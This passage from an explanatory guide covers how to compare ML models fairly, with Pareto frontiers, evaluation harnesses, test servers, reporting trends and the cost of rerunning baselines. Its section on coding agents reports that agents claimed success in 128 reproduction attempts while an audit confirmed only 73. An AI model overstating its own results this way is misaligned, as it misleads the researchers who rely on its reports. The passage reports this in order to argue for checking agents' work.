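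### Checking a baseline before changing its setting

As with any rerun baseline, N should first try to match A's published score by training A on a random split like the one in its paper and checking that it scores close to 95.0%. N should then change only the split. Three runs with different seeds would help distinguish a mistake from ordinary variation.

An experiment with AI agents provides some evidence for this habit. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one main result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

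Successful attempts also used the original authors' main script more often (58 of 73) than failed attempts did (160 of 299). This may be partly because papers with released code are easier to reproduce anyway. The difference was smaller for small trial runs, which occurred in 45 of the 73 successes and 148 of the 299 failures.

Rerunning a paper's original code sometimes fails to reproduce the published score. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of moving models to a different type of processor, compared the moved version with a GPU rerun of the original when both missed the published score. A comparison table can also use the rerun score as its baseline, provided that it prints the published score too.

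### Accuracy-latency plots and the Pareto frontier

Accuracy and prediction time from the table can be plotted with time on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The best models are near the top left. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier.

In the repaired table, N dominates B because it is faster and has a higher score. A and N are both on the frontier, since A is more accurate and N is faster. Someone who can wait only 10 ms per image would choose N, while someone who can wait 20 ms might prefer A.

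Even a small difference that arose by chance can decide which models are on the frontier. The plot needs error bars because N's accuracy lead over B may be due to chance. B could return to the frontier if another training run made it slightly more accurate than N.

All prediction times on one plot must come from the same device. Model A takes 19 ms on the small device, so plotting its original values of 95.0% and 8 ms would wrongly show it meeting a 10 ms limit. Multiplying all server times by a fixed factor would not solve this, because the models' order by speed can change from one device to another. Changing the numerical precision on a single GPU was enough to reverse the order of the medium-sized detectors D-FINE and RF-DETR.

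The inputs also have to match for a fair comparison of prediction times. Beskorovainyi timed his classifier Ru-Jev and an open model called Laya on the same Apple M4 processor. Both choose among answer options supplied by the user. Ru-Jev scores each option separately, so it went from taking 1.2 times as long as Laya with two options to 2.4 times as long with eighteen.

The table gives the accuracy of both releases of Ru-Jev on two datasets that neither was trained on. Only the newer release was timed, but the older one has the same architecture and should take about as long.

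| Model | Time with five options (ms) | Emotions: accuracy (%) | News headlines: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ru-Jev 1.1 | About 33 | 45.5 | 65.2 |
| Ru-Jev 1.3 | 32.8 | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| Laya | 17.8 | 60.5 | 61.0 |

On emotions, Laya dominates both releases and is the only model on the frontier. On headlines, Ru-Jev 1.1 is also on the frontier because it is more accurate than Laya, though slower. The headline task has six options, so the times there would be slightly longer. A frontier is therefore specific to the dataset as well as the device, and a model missing from it may still be the best choice for other data.

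### The satellite-image audit's six recommendations

Corley and colleagues drew six recommendations from their audit of satellite-image papers. For most of them they also accept something cheaper.

| Recommendation | Problem found in the audit | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Release weights under a named licence | 39% of papers released none | State what prevents the release |
| Test on a shared core of benchmarks | 50 of 143 papers used none of the ten most common | Use at least three from a common set |
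| Mark copied and rerun baselines | Published scores for one model often disagree | None, but marking costs almost nothing |
| Report the variation over at least three full runs | Papers rarely do so for segmentation | Say that the result comes from one run, and claim less |
| Build one shared evaluation harness | Existing toolkits leave many choices to each team | Explain why the harness does not suit the model |
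| Separate the effect of the data from that of the design | 94 of 126 papers used a unique mix of pretraining data | Add one comparison on a documented subset of public data |

The audit is good evidence that these problems exist. It does not test whether the recommendations would solve them, because the field has not yet adopted those recommendations.

The audited papers used 401 different benchmarks, and the number that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. This gives little support to the objection that a young field will settle on common standards by itself, at least for benchmarks.

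Another objection is that a shared core encourages researchers to design models for those few datasets. Corley and colleagues accept this risk and suggest updating the core in numbered versions and adding tests on regions and periods it does not cover.

They also advise reviewers not to insist on all six points. A reviewer should ask which missing check could change the paper's main claim. For model N, this would be B's missing prediction time if the paper claims that N is faster, and the training and tuning of both models if it claims that N has a better architecture.

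### Harnesses, test servers and leaderboards

An evaluation harness is shared software that runs and scores every model the same way. Corley and colleagues distinguish it from a dataset bundle, which supplies files, splits and sample scripts but leaves each team to write its own training loop. Two teams using the same bundle can still choose different learning rates, image crops or ways of averaging the score.

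A good evaluation harness gives each task definition a version number and tests submissions automatically. An outsider can then reproduce a score from the model and task names. One example is lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models.

Scores from a harness are comparable only with other scores from the same version of it. Different harnesses can run the same test differently, as when the four evaluation libraries used four different prompts for the same science questions. Shared settings can also suit one model better than another. A table should therefore name the harness and its version, and note any changes to the settings.

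A test server keeps the test labels secret. Researchers upload their predictions, and the server scores them all with the same code. Every model is therefore tested on the same examples, and nobody can train directly on the test labels. Teams could still use their test scores to choose between versions of a model, so organisers usually limit how often a team may submit, or keep a second hidden part of the test set for the final decision, as Netflix did.

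A server that receives only predictions can't check how a model was trained or how fast it runs. If the organisers shut the server down, later researchers may not be able to add models to the comparison.

Leaderboards make it easier to find strong baselines. In Ritzert's data on graph learning, papers understated baselines less often on the datasets of the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a manually maintained leaderboard. The leaderboard may have helped, but the evidence is weak because those datasets differ from the others in many ways. Papers also understated baselines less often on a fairly recent group of datasets, perhaps because researchers had less time to publish better scores for the same methods.

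Ritzert's leaderboard adds missing simple baselines and the three best entries when it displays a paper's results. It is useful for choosing which models to rerun, but the rule for copied numbers still applies to its scores because they may come from different protocols.

### Predictions for every test example

Publishing a model's prediction for each test example takes little effort or storage. For N, the file would have 2,000 lines and take up less than 100 kB if it contained only the image names, predicted classes and confidence values. Later researchers could use it to apply a different metric or run a paired test without running N.

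Beskorovainyi released the individual answers of his two classifiers, an older and a newer release. Each answered exactly 8,120 of 10,157 questions correctly, so a table of accuracies would show no difference between them. However, 840 questions were answered correctly only by the older release, and another 840 only by the newer one. Replacing the older release with the newer one would therefore change many answers but leave the accuracy the same.

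A shared harness doesn't guarantee that anyone keeps these files. Qin and Tong tried to recheck a past claim for each of 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a large public collection of tests for AI models, from the saved evidence. They could do so for only 14. Often, outputs from the compared models were missing or nobody had linked the evidence to the claim.

Rerunning the evaluations would not fill this gap, because new outputs could not show how the old result arose. The count covers one version of one collection and applies a strict standard, so it is not an estimate for all benchmarks. Still, it suggests that authors should save the outputs when they publish the score.

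### Has reporting improved?

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences for seven items: pseudocode, code, public data, data split, hardware, software versions and experimental settings. The percentages are based only on papers with experiments.

| Papers that | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
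|---|---|---|
| Link to their code | 13 | 69 |
| Use public data | 68 | 91 |
| Do both | 11 | 64 |
| Report at least five of the seven items | 8 | 43 |
| Report all seven | 0.1 | 1.7 |

Code sharing has clearly improved, but progress in describing data splits has slowed. The share of papers that describe their split rose by 2.2 percentage points a year until 2018 and by only 0.4 points a year from 2019 to 2024. The survey's seven items did not include uncertainty, so it can't show whether error bars have become more common.

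All five conferences introduced a reproducibility checklist or similar guideline during this period. Coakley and colleagues compared the yearly trend before and after for each item at each conference. Improvement was faster afterwards in only 15 of 35 cases, about what chance would produce. The main exception was hardware, especially at NeurIPS, where the share of papers describing it began to rise by almost 12 percentage points a year.

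Checklists may still be useful despite this. Some items had little room to improve, and there was no version of each conference without a checklist to compare against. Still, a checklist alone seems unlikely to fix how papers report splits.

A link to code also doesn't mean that the code can produce the paper's table. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used an AI agent to check 100 randomly chosen papers. Of these, 87 had released code, but the agent found the code behind every result it traced for only 8 papers. The agent may have missed some code, but researchers checked 120 of the problems it reported and judged only 1.7% incorrect.

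Released weights are less common than released code. Salunkhe and colleagues classified 687 papers from the same conference and found that 33% had released code, data and weights. Another 44% lacked the weights, so anyone using those models as baselines would have to retrain them.

### What reruns cost

Repairing the invented table could be cheap. If one training run of A takes 12 hours on a rented GPU at $2 an hour, three runs on a random split and three on the official split would cost $144. Scoring B's weights and timing the three models would add very little. If each run of A took 1,000 GPU hours instead, the six runs would cost $12,000, which many university groups could not afford.

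Each team that publishes a new paper usually reruns the baselines itself, so ten teams may rerun the same baseline. A shared harness could avoid most of this repeated work if the teams accepted one carefully checked run.

Some outside support is available for reproducing published results. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked for it in a public challenge to reproduce papers from that conference. Participants had claimed all the places by 17 July, two days after the start. Academic credit matters too, and the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) became an official part of the NeurIPS conference this year and accepted 16 papers.

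Coding agents reduce the human work involved. In Salunkhe and colleagues' experiment, the success rate depended strongly on what the original authors had released.

| Released by the authors | Best agent | Results reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 |
| Code and data | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 |
| Data only | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15 |

An attempt cost $12.21 on average, or $66 per confirmed success, counting failures. These figures include the agents and their GPU time, but not the work of choosing the target or checking the result. Every experiment was also fairly small, estimated to need at most 96 hours on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU. Only one of the 48 attempts in the most expensive group succeeded.

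The success rates probably understate what agents could do by the end of 2026, because cost kept the team from testing Claude, GPT or Gemini models. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) tested OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, on four papers without giving it their authors' code. Completion was stable across three runs per paper, and two of the papers needed only a laptop. Four papers are too few to estimate a general success rate.

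*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that Claude Code fully reproduced 78% of the social science papers tested. This figure may not apply to deep learning, because reproducing a statistical analysis usually takes much less compute than training a network.

An agent's result still needs checking. In the NeurIPS experiment, the agents reported success in 128 attempts, but the separate audit confirmed only 73. In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the right procedure but did not come close enough to the published score. The team could not tell whether the agent, the random seed or the hardware was responsible. If researchers used agents' reruns as baselines without checking them, they would fill their tables with weak baselines.

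People using agents can also reach different conclusions about the same paper. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants in the challenge examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, and some claimed refutations turned out to be wrong.

Agents don't make GPUs cheaper either. GPU time accounted for 78% of the cost in the NeurIPS experiment and about $10,800 of the $11,800 total in *Athanor* (2026), where agents ran a four-day research project on training language models.

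Agents therefore already make it practical to rerun many small experiments with released code, as long as someone checks the result against the published score. They help much less when training takes a lot of compute or the code is missing.

A small group can save money by rerunning the cheapest version of an experiment that still tests its claim. Participants in the ICML challenge had to run the real experiment unless the setup was unavailable or infeasible, in which case they could use a simplified substitute if they labelled it clearly (Hugging Face, 2026). The same rule would work for a baseline in a comparison table.

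If the group has the resources for only one rerun, it should choose the baseline closest to its main claim. For N, that is B, because both are small models for the same kind of device and B's weights are available. A's accuracy can stay in a separate column until someone has the resources to retrain A.
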